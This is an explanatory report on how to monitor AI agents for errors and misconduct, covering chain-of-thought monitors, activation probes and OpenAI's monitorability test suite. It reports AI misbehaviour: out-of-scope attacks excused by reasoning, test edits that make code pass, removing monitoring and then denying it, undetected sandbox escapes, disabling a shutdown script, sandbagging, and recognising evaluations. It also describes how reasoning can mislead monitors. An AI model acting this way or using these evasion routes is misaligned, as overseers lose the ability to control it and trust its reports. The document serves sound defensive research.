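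Exame notes that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does not state how many runs the comparison included or explain why the monitor did worse. Without the number of runs, readers can't tell how much of the difference might be chance. Interpreting the difference also requires the false-positive rates. If the monitor raised fewer false alarms with the chain of thought, it may have become more lenient without getting worse at telling violations from sound runs.

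Persuasion is a plausible explanation, but the figures do not establish it. A long chain of thought may also have distracted the monitor from a revealing action. AISI also points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

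Another AISI test shows what a persuasive excuse might look like. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead. It reasoned, for example, that the action was harmless or that nothing explicitly forbade it. It is unknown whether such excuses swayed the monitor in the other test.

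Misleading reasoning is most dangerous when the agent's actions look ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitors may miss a problem if most of the evidence for it is in the reasoning.

Monitors that read the agent's reasoning usually do better than monitors that see only its actions, so these results do not mean that developers should hide the reasoning. Its effect on the monitor probably depends on whether the reasoning reveals the problem or explains it away.

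An agent's honest mistake can also mislead a monitor, especially one that lacks the same knowledge. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, monitors given a false reference answer often passed errors that they had found without it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers supplied the false answer, but an agent that confidently reports a wrong result might have a similar effect.

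### Comparing the reasoning with the actions

A monitor can check whether each claim in the reasoning matches a tool call or result, and whether each important action has a stated reason. Claims without a match are unsupported, and an important action without a stated reason suggests that the written reasoning is incomplete.

An example from OpenAI's 2025 experiments shows what this comparison can catch. The company had penalised an agent whenever a monitor flagged its thoughts, which can make reasoning less informative. The agent's chain of thought reads like ordinary debugging of a counter that increases too early, but its edit removes the check from the test, so the test passes whatever the counter does. OpenAI says the trick was possible only because the monitor saw nothing but the chain of thought.

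The same comparison works on honest errors as well as misbehaviour. If an agent writes that it has updated both configuration files after editing only one, the tool calls show the mistake. The comparison can also expose gaps in an agent's final report. OpenAI says in an overview, which the same blogger quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its newer models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report their work. A monitor with the tool results can list the obstacles itself and check the report against the list.

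AISI's monitor missed 51 per cent of the violations even though it had both the agent's actions and its reasoning. A stricter prompt could require the monitor to quote the instruction or tool result that justifies each important action, rather than accept the agent's explanation. Comparing the reasoning with the actions also fails if neither reveals what influenced the agent. For example, unnecessary preparation can look like ordinary caution.

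### Judging the actions first

To limit how much the agent's reasoning can persuade the monitor, a system can call the monitor twice. In the first call, the monitor receives the instructions, tool calls and tool results, and flags possible problems. In the second, it also receives the chain of thought and may add flags. It may withdraw an earlier flag only if it can cite an instruction or a tool result that resolves the problem.

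The simplest version keeps every flag from both calls. The system then misses a problem only if both calls miss it, so

combined miss rate ≤ the smaller of the two miss rates

combined false-positive rate ≤ the sum of the two false-positive rates

In AISI's test, this would have kept the miss rate at 19 per cent or lower, if the first call gave the same verdicts as the monitor that saw only actions. However, it requires a second call and raises more false alarms. If one call wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound runs and the other 3 per cent, the combined rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

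The evidence for this order is indirect. In the physics experiment, asking for a verdict first helped monitors locate errors but did not prevent every wrong withdrawal, which is a reason to restrict withdrawals as well.

The first call also has weaknesses. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64 per cent of the model's test runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test covered only misbehaviour, but it shows that actions alone can look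 innocent.

Just before line 18 of the invented account-deletion trajectory, the first call would reveal the failed backups, the wrong date and the unchecked legal-hold column.

In line 17, the agent plays down two of these points by describing the backup as only a precaution and relying on the filter to deal with the holds. A monitor that read this first might accept it. Under the withdrawal rule, neither statement removes a flag, because neither refers to a tool result. The second call is still necessary because only the chain of thought shows that the agent misread "some" in line 3. This call can also catch a false step before any action depends on it.

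### Using a monitor from another model family

Two monitors are most useful together when they miss different errors. If each misses 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they miss exactly the same errors. Models from the same family are likely to be closer to 20 per cent, because they share much of their training.

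AISI's reported comparison used only GPT-6.2 Astra, so it does not show whether another model family would do better. The physics experiment gives some reason for caution, because the false reference answers misled monitors from different developers. A second family may help when a mistaken belief is specific to one model, but not when the agent's argument would convince most models. In that case, a calculation or a database query is a better safeguard than another model's opinion.

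A developer may also not want to send its model's raw reasoning to a competitor, and the other family's model may be a weaker monitor. Before adopting a pair, a developer should run both models on labelled errors and count how many they both miss, because this number can't be calculated from their separate accuracy scores.

### Asking a follow-up question

In a study by Guan and colleagues, asking the agent follow-up questions improved detection of misbehaviour. But the answers come from the same model, so they can be false or incomplete. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring from a program and then denied it when a developer asked.

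When an agent has made an error without noticing, a question that requires evidence is more useful than "Are you sure?", which invites the agent to repeat its argument. At line 4 of the account-deletion trajectory, the monitor could ask which tool result shows that the legal-hold column is complete. There is no such result, so the agent would have to run a check or admit that it had made an assumption. If it claimed to have checked, the monitor could search the trajectory and find that it had not.

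If the monitor flags a possible influence on the agent's decision, the system can test for it without relying on the agent's explanation, by rerunning the step in a copy of the environment with that influence removed. In the earlier coding example, it would delete the outdated comment and check whether the agent still chose the same time limit. The system needs to rerun the step several times, because a model's choices can vary between identical attempts. This method works for both honest errors and misbehaviour, but it uses extra computation, and the monitor must first identify a possible influence that the agent's written reasoning left out.

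## Adding signals from inside the model

Rerunning a step without a suspected influence works only if the monitor can guess which influence the agent left out of its written reasoning. The model's activations provide evidence that does not depend on what the agent wrote. Developers usually read them by training a probe to detect one property, such as whether a step contains an error.

### How a probe is built

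A developer builds a probe in five steps:

1. Collect labelled trajectories. People or programs mark each step as sound or flawed.
2. Run the text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the flawed steps from the sound ones.
4. Set a threshold on separate examples, so that the false-positive rate is acceptable.
5. Test the probe on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

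The classifier is a short formula:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the weights that give flawed steps high scores and sound steps low ones. Take an invented model with only two activations, where h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the step. A real layer has thousands of activations for each token.

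In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on 100 mathematics problems. They labelled each chain of thought by whether its final answer was wrong, recorded the activations at its last token, and fitted a separate probe at each of several layers. They kept the layer whose probe did best on held-out examples. These labels are easy to produce because a program can check the answers, but they train the probe to predict a wrong answer, not to find the faulty step.

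The developer must also decide how to combine the scores of the many tokens in a long text. Averaging them is simplest, but one wrong sentence in a long run barely changes the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens did better. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but a single bad step in an agent's trajectory poses the same difficulty.

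Running a probe adds only the short calculation above, because the model computes the activations anyway. A language-model monitor has to process the text again. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, which makes probes attractive as the first layer of a deployed system. Collecting the labels and training the probe still take effort.

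The activations exist only inside the running model, so building a probe requires access to the model's weights. A company can probe its own models, and anyone can probe an open model on their own hardware. A customer who uses a closed model through a commercial API receives only text, and can use a probe only if the provider runs it.

### What a probe adds to the text

Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen flawed case a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. On new mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues' probes had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.96, depending on the model. One model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains of reasoning and 4.87 for right ones, so its ratings gave little warning of errors.

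After only the first step of reasoning, a probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, but "conceal" is too strong, because a better reader might have found more in the text. The result for the best model is also less certain than it looks, since the paper reports 0.95 in one test and 0.80 in another with 89 problems.

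*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison between a probe and the text. Its text classifier used eleven features of the whole chain, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77 on two sizes of the Qwen3 model, while the probe scored 0.81 on both. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum difference the researchers had decided in advance would count. The two studies used different models and problems, but together they suggest that much of what a probe detects is also visible in the wording.

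Probes were poor at locating the error. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the model from many points in each failed chain to find the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. No single probe located this step better than a rule that used only the chain's length and guessed a fixed, late position. On the larger model, the main probe failed to flag 81 per cent of the chains that one step had ruined, compared with 47 per cent of those in which the model could still have recovered at every point tested. The researchers suspect that their labels, which came from only a few restarts per step, were too noisy for a probe to do much better.

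A probe's score also doesn't identify the error the agent needs to correct. When Yuan and colleagues had models retry every problem, accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. Retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by just 1 point. A high score is therefore more useful for deciding when to call a language-model monitor, which can quote the faulty passage and explain the problem.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives some evidence that linear probes can predict from the first round of interaction that an agent will eventually fail, and that they do this better than monitors that use only its behaviour. But a probe could do this by detecting hard tasks, before the agent has made any mistake. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets out a fairer test, which compares failed and successful runs of the same task and checks the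 probe against a simple measure of run length. Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison on mathematics problems and found that wrong attempts scored higher on average than right attempts at the same problem, although the gap was small for one of the four models.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe could detect from an agent's activations that it needed to call a tool, even when the agent went on without calling one. In the invented account-deletion trajectory, the agent assumes at line 4 that the legal-hold column is reliable and never looks at it. Such a probe might give a warning there, but it could not show that the column is out of date.

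### The Cognitive Companion study

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) compared how well a probe and a language-model monitor detect agents that loop, drift from the task or get stuck. They call the paper a feasibility study, and most of it concerns one small open model, Gemma 4 E4B.

Khan and Khan write that such degradation affects up to 30 per cent of hard tasks. They take that figure from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured only looping. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30 per cent of its responses to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. On the hardest problems, the small model looped in 51 per cent of its responses. It always produced the most likely next token in these tests, and looping largely disappeared when Pipis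 and colleagues made its choice of tokens more random. Khan and Khan used a random setting, so the 30 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often their own agents degraded.

The language-model monitor was a second call to the same model. After every two steps, it read the three latest steps, judged whether the agent was on track, and wrote guidance if it was not. The system added the guidance to the agent's context. The probe read layer 28 of the model's 42 layers, averaged the activations over the last ten tokens, and triggered an intervention when its score passed 0.55.

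In two sessions on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), the language-model version reduced repetition by 52 to 62 per cent. Khan and Khan measured repetition by the word overlap between consecutive steps. The monitor's calls took about 11 per cent of total running time.

The researchers then tried both monitors on six tasks, running each task three times per condition. The table shows the effect on the quality of the agent's work as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. An effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

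| Task | Expected problem | Language-model monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Start-up design | Drift | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | Drift | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | Little, as the task has a clear end | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Little, as the task has a clear end | +0.77 | +0.73 |

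The language-model monitor's average effect was +0.05 on quality and close to zero on repetition, so the large reduction on the liar paradox did not generalize. The probe's average effect on quality was +0.47, and it added no measurable running time.

Khan and Khan conclude that the benefit depends on the type of task. They recommend monitoring tasks prone to looping or drift and leaving structured tasks alone. Their results support this only weakly. Results on the two looping tasks moved in opposite directions, as did the language-model monitor's results on the two structured tasks. The paper's averages by task type also don't match its individual results. It lists the probe's average on structured tasks as 0.00, but the two figures in the table average about +0.37.

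The quality scores are uncertain too. The model graded its own work, and each condition had only three runs, so chance could have affected the results a lot. In some experiments, the monitored agent matched or outperformed the unmonitored one even though the monitor never intervened, which points to chance or biased grading.

The probe was trained on only 35 steps, ten of them degraded, and the labels came from the language-model monitor, so it could have learned that monitor's mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out examples, but a later round of data collection produced only three degraded steps, too few to measure accuracy. The training tasks also overlapped with the test tasks. Tests on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters used only the language-model version, and its guidance did not improve the researchers' measure of quality. The study shows that a probe can run beside an agent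 without slowing it noticeably, but not whether the probe detects degradation on unfamiliar tasks.

### The pragmatic approach and its critics

A developer choosing between a prompt, a probe and a more elaborate method needs a way to compare them. In December 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind proposed trying the simplest methods first and judging each one on a proxy task drawn from a concrete safety goal.

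The team's own experience led to this position. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. Nanda says he learned little from their early work on how accurately the tool reconstructed activations. Practical tasks were more informative. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting new explanations, but they did worse than linear probes and other simple methods when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. A loop or a missing check is a known target, so this result favours probes for error monitoring.

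Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a model's behavior by reading its chain of thought and testing changes to the prompt, without using activations. Nanda's team did this when they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority, although its behavior looked like resistance to being shut down. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

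For an error monitor, the proxy task could be a set of labelled trajectories from realistic work. The developer would first measure how many errors a prompted monitor catches at a fixed false-positive rate, then keep a probe only if it catches more errors, or the same errors with less computation.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a method can improve a metric without teaching anyone how the model works. He treats understanding and intervention as separate measures of success, and expects researchers who try to track both to end up using only the metric. Work that could lead to understanding would then lose support because a simpler method scores higher. Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, partly because such understanding would make it much easier to work out what is happening in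 a model.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows why the objection matters. A probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. Further tests showed that it had learned to recognise the format of the tasks, and that the model's reasoning did not differ between the three kinds. A developer who saw only the accuracy score would have believed that the probe detected how the model reasoned.

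Nanda had already answered part of this objection. He argues that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test, and that a proxy task is worth using only if success on it would bring the real goal closer. The task can also test understanding directly if researchers use their explanation of a model to predict its behavior and then check the prediction. In the format experiment, a perfect score was misleading, but researchers needed further measurements to discover the mistake.

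The pragmatic approach has the stronger case in error monitoring, because the goal is to catch errors and researchers can measure how many are caught. The objection still applies when conditions change. A developer who doesn't know what a probe responds to cannot predict where it will fail, so the test cases need to vary at least as much as the agent's real work.

### Computation that never reaches the text

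Some interpretability researchers argue that monitoring will eventually have to depend on models' internal states, whatever the results of current comparisons. A model performs a large computation for every token it writes. Training might get more of this computation into the text, but no chain of thought could record all of it, so a monitor that reads only text will miss some of it.

The evidence in earlier sections supports the premise. In *Reasoning Theater*, probes could often identify an answer well before the text favoured it, and AISI has found that newer models can solve harder problems without written steps. But the argument shows only that the text is incomplete, not that probes can supply what is missing. Computation that never reaches the text is also the hardest to label, because there is no sentence for a person to mark as false. Labels based on final answers avoid this problem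 only where someone can check the answer, and they do not identify what went wrong.

### Labels, new tasks and retrained models

Even for errors that people can recognise, examples of a rare type may be hard to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam or dishonest answers, using between one and ten examples of the target. Adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of target and ordinary examples. Doubling the target examples with ones written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding larger numbers of generated examples made the probes worse. Faulty inferences may be harder to detect than spam, which the researchers call a relatively simple concept for a modern model.

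Probes have had mixed results when conditions change. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which item in its input goes with which. A probe trained once and then left unchanged was a better signal of these errors than the model's own confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed together, the probe was still better on five of the six. By contrast, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Training on four additional styles helped them handle unseen styles. That study concerned deception, but an error probe could also learn the style of its training examples, so those examples should cover several kinds of task and several writing styles.

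Further training can make a working probe useless because it changes how the model represents information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps. The information was often still there, but arranged differently. The researchers ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model, then fitted a mapping that rotates, stretches and shifts one set of activations to match the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without new labels.

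Updates to finished models can have a similar effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that retraining probes on the updated model recovered most of their lost performance. Updates aimed at privacy did the most damage to the probes that detected private information. An update meant to reduce calculation errors might therefore disrupt a probe that detects them, although the study did not test this.

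Some probes still work well after further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes transferred successfully to models trained on another model's outputs, even though the direction each probe reads had moved. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that identify who wrote a text transferred with little loss when they read activations within the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Developers can't tell in advance how well a probe will transfer after an update, so it is safest to keep a fixed set of labelled trajectories, run the probe on them after every update, and refit it before relying on its scores again.

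## Testing whether a monitor works

A developer can compare probes, prompted monitors and outside checks by testing them on a fixed set of labelled trajectories. The comparison should use a score that is low for a useless monitor. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be high for a useless monitor when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of an agent's runs contain a serious error, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate. A monitor that catches every error but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound runs is only 98 per cent accurate, although it is far more useful.

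### A score for rare errors

Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring flawed and sound runs separately. Their score multiplies the true-positive rate (TPR) by the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of sound runs that the monitor leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two rates, or the square root of their product. Guan and colleagues square it to penalise failures more heavily. The squared score is also easier to interpret, because it is close to the true-positive rate when the monitor raises few false alarms. The table compares it with balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, which Yeadon and colleagues used in their physics experiment.

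| Monitor | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most errors, few false alarms | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.855 |
| Flags everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flags half of all runs at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Many studies report another score, F1, which combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. F1 depends on how common errors are, as well as on how good the monitor is at recognising them. For a monitor with true-positive and true-negative rates of 0.99, F1 is 0.99 if half of the runs contain an error but 0.66 if only one run in 100 does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. A better agent makes fewer errors, which lowers F1, so a developer who relied on F1 might wrongly conclude that the monitor had got worse. A useless monitor can also have a high F1. If 90 per cent of runs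 contain an error, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of 0.95.

One weakness of g-mean² is that it weights misses and false alarms equally. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a true-negative rate of 0.90 also scores 0.855, but it wrongly flags twice as many sound runs as the monitor in the top row. Developers should therefore report both rates alongside the score, especially because even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of extra work when errors are rare.

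### Three kinds of test

To calculate these rates, testers need to know the truth about each run, which is hard to establish when the question is why a model did something. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test, each of which establishes the truth differently.

An intervention test, like the hint test, changes one thing in the model's input and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the result. In one test, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms and case records. The researchers then add the patient's own opinion, which they set to the correct diagnosis. If the model gives that diagnosis more often with the opinion than without it, the opinion had an effect, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. The researchers always tell the monitor that the model saw the opinion, even when it did not, so the monitor can't use its instructions to distinguish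 the two versions.

No one can say which individual diagnoses the opinion caused, because the model would have reached some of them anyway. The researchers can only calculate a minimum:

minimum share caused by the change = (rate with the change − rate without it) / rate with the change

Guan and colleagues illustrate this with a four-option question. A model that guesses picks any given option 25 per cent of the time. Suppose that, when given a hint, it follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. It then picks the hinted option 85 per cent of the time. From the 25 and 85 per cent rates alone, a tester can conclude only that the hint caused at least (85 − 25) / 85, or 71 per cent, of the hinted answers. The true figure is 80 / 85, or 94 per cent. A monitor that flags at least 71 per cent of the hinted answers therefore gets a full true-positive score. For true negatives,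 the researchers take the geometric mean of the rates with and without the change, so that good results on one version don't mask poor results on the other.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one problem, the model must find the speed of a muon, an unstable particle, that travels 1,000 metres in a laboratory before it decays. Experts listed three methods: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, and time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. A model that gives the right speed has almost certainly used one of these, and the monitor has to find at least one in the chain of thought. The test leaves out wrong answers, so the score is the true-positive rate.

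An outcome-property test uses tasks whose result shows what the agent did. One group of coding tasks comes with tests that a program should be able to pass only if the agent cheated, for example because they require an impossibly short running time. If the program passes, the monitor has to detect the cheating.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to find | Does it measure detection of honest error? | Does it measure detection of misconduct? |
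|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The influence that changed the answer | Only indirectly, by showing whether a monitor could trace an error to its source | In some cases, such as deliberate underperformance |
| Process | The method behind a correct answer | No, because it leaves out wrong answers | No |
| Outcome-property | Signs of harmful or dishonest behaviour | Not in the current tests | Yes |

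In the test closest to error monitoring, the agent lacks something it needs. In one version, researchers remove the image of a chart and have the agent answer questions about it. A false claim of success counts as misbehaviour in this test, but a merely confused agent could make the same claim, and a monitor could catch it in the same way.

Guan and colleagues note that outcome-property tests can concern things other than misbehaviour. A test of whether a monitor detects errors could use ordinary coding tasks, with hidden tests to establish whether the agent's program was wrong. The monitor would have to judge whether the program was wrong from the agent's trajectory, without seeing the hidden tests.

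### Results from OpenAI's models

The chain of thought was more useful to monitors than the actions and final answers, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions but had the least informative chain of thought of the models tested.

The monitors did worst when an agent without the necessary tools claimed to have finished. Guan and colleagues point out that this lie takes no complicated reasoning, so the agent doesn't need to write any. An honest mistake in an easy step may leave just as little text. In the other outcome-property tests, most low scores came from false alarms. Some of these were questionable because the monitor often flagged agents that had tried and failed to sabotage a task, which the original labels counted as innocent. The researchers filtered the data to reduce this problem.

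Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can therefore be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, though this takes more computation. Letting a weak monitor think for longer also helped, and it helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought. It is less certain that longer chains make errors easier to catch. They give the monitor more reasoning to check, but they also contain more sound steps that it might wrongly flag, and none of the tests measured that trade-off.

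Guan and colleagues also tracked two large reinforcement learning runs, one for o3 and one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It tended to rise and fall with the length of the chain of thought. On two of the simpler tests, o3 became harder to monitor during training, probably because it wrote less. The average result is therefore reassuring only if models keep writing long chains of thought.

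The researchers tested whether the suite could detect a real loss of monitorability by deliberately causing one. They rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model's monitorability score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and some of its chains of thought shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". They also rewarded a model for not mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations recorded a drop, so a narrower suite could easily have missed it.

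All the monitors in these experiments were OpenAI models. They may have interpreted other OpenAI models more easily because they write in similar ways, so comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons among OpenAI models.

### The April 2026 release

Other developers can now run much of the suite. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for calculating g-mean² (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), but left out tests that rely on private or restricted data. The release also includes a program that demonstrates a full evaluation with simulated model and monitor outputs, but OpenAI does not maintain it. OpenAI added results from the full suite to the published safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and plans to include them in future reports as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring.

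The release corrected a fault in the intervention tests. The researchers run each problem 30 times with a change and 30 times without it. The original method kept every problem on which the target behaviour was more common with the change. But a change that has no effect will still produce a positive difference about half the time by chance. The monitor is then marked down for missing an influence that did not exist.

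Keeping only the large differences is not enough to solve this, because some of the largest will be flukes, and the same runs would then exaggerate the effect in the score. The new method splits the runs at random:

1. Use 60 per cent of the runs from each version to decide whether the effect is real. The difference must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance.
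2. If the problem passes, calculate the score from the other 40 per cent, provided that they also show a positive difference.

The decision to keep or drop a problem uses 18 of the 30 runs of each version. Suppose a model gives the target answer in 4 of 18 runs without a hint. If it gives that answer in 12 runs with the hint, the difference in rates is 0.44, above the threshold of 0.29, so the problem is kept. If it gives that answer in only 7 runs with the hint, the difference is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.30, so the problem is dropped.

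The correction changed one result in a way that matters for error monitoring. In a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. When Guan and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that many of the wrong answers differed from the one the prompt had suggested. The model had often just made mistakes, which the test counted as sandbagging that the monitor missed. Under the new method, so few problems show a real effect late in training that the researchers no longer report a score for that stage.

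In the same post, Guan and colleagues explain why a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning. An agent doing a long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the working. An error monitor has a harder task if the agent skips the step and uses 5 instead of 4, because it then has to detect that a later figure doesn't fit. The suite has no test for this.

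### Weaknesses that outside researchers found

In August 2026, outside researchers who had used the released tests published a critique of the suite. They welcomed it but argued that its intervention tests use too little data, some of its coding labels are wrong, and much of it provides little evidence about harmful behaviour.

The correction for noise causes the shortage of data. The critics gave hints to three versions of a small DeepSeek model, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. On average, 19 to 24 per cent of the 90 problems from a mathematics competition passed the filter. Only 3 to 5 per cent of a set of 500 mathematics problems did, which leaves about 15 to 25 problems. Different problems also pass for different models, so two models may be scored on different sets of problems.

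This objection is sound for comparisons between agents, although stronger models might react to the hints differently. A developer could compare two agents on the problems that pass the filter for both, but that would leave even fewer problems. The objection matters less when choosing between monitors for a single agent, because the filter depends only on the agent's answers. Every monitor is therefore tested on the same problems, and the remaining difficulty is that there are few of them.

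The criticism of the coding labels is more serious. The suite sets its "impossible" limits by reducing the length or running time of a reference solution by a random factor. These limits are reliably impossible only if the reference solution is close to the best one. In one task, the reference program had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program of 93 characters. The suite would label this program as cheating and mark a monitor wrong for correctly calling it honest.

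Very strict limits caused a different problem. Given a limit of 20 characters for a task whose reference solution had 456, the model decided that the limit must be a typo, changed it to 2,000 in the test file, and solved the task properly. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but acknowledge that the case is unclear. It is easier to classify as an error, because whatever its motive, the agent treated a guess about its instructions as fact and acted on it without asking.

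The critics rebuilt the tasks and ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on them 750 times, and 72 runs passed all the tests. In the variant with a limit on running time and an instruction not to cheat, all 14 passing runs were genuine solutions. When the critics counted only the clear hacks as cheating, the monitor's score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points. On the tasks with a limit on running time but no such instruction, the score stayed at zero under every definition of cheating, because the monitor flagged none of the passing runs. Wrong labels therefore explain only some of the monitor's failures.

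These numbers come from one agent, which used the same model as the monitor, and one person sorted the runs, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But the 93-character program shows that the labels can be wrong. Guan and colleagues had found similar problems in the outcome-property tests, where the few misses outside the missing-tool tasks seemed to come from incorrect labels. The remedy is for someone to read every run that passes an impossible test before counting it.

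The critics also argue that only outcome-property tests show how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and that intervention tests measure at best how well a model reports what affected its answer. In their original paper, Guan and colleagues hoped that neutral tests would still give some signal about misbehaviour when models misbehave too rarely to study. They found some correlation between the different kinds of test on current models, but it might not last in future models. For error monitoring, the critics are right to prefer known outcomes, but the present outcome-property tests cover misbehaviour rather than honest mistakes. The shared collection of real incidents that the critics propose would help with both kinds of failure if contributors included honest mistakes.

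### How monitorability is changing

A good test result can also go out of date. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026, AISI asked experts how oversight of AI systems might weaken and what could preserve it. Many expected models to need written reasoning less as they improve. They thought that training models to be easier to oversee could become one of the main ways to preserve oversight, but most such methods are at an early stage. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will become standard. Much of the testing in this field uses honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and the experts also disagreed about whether these produce meaningful evidence.

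By December, AISI had its own evidence from pre-release tests by Taylor and colleagues. The decline they found has not been steady in every test. In the sandbox test where Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, the newest model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent, 凤凰网 reports. That was still more than twice the rate for earlier models.

AISI also found signs that models recognise tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An agent that suspects it is being tested may reason or act differently than it would on real tasks, so a monitor's score on artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

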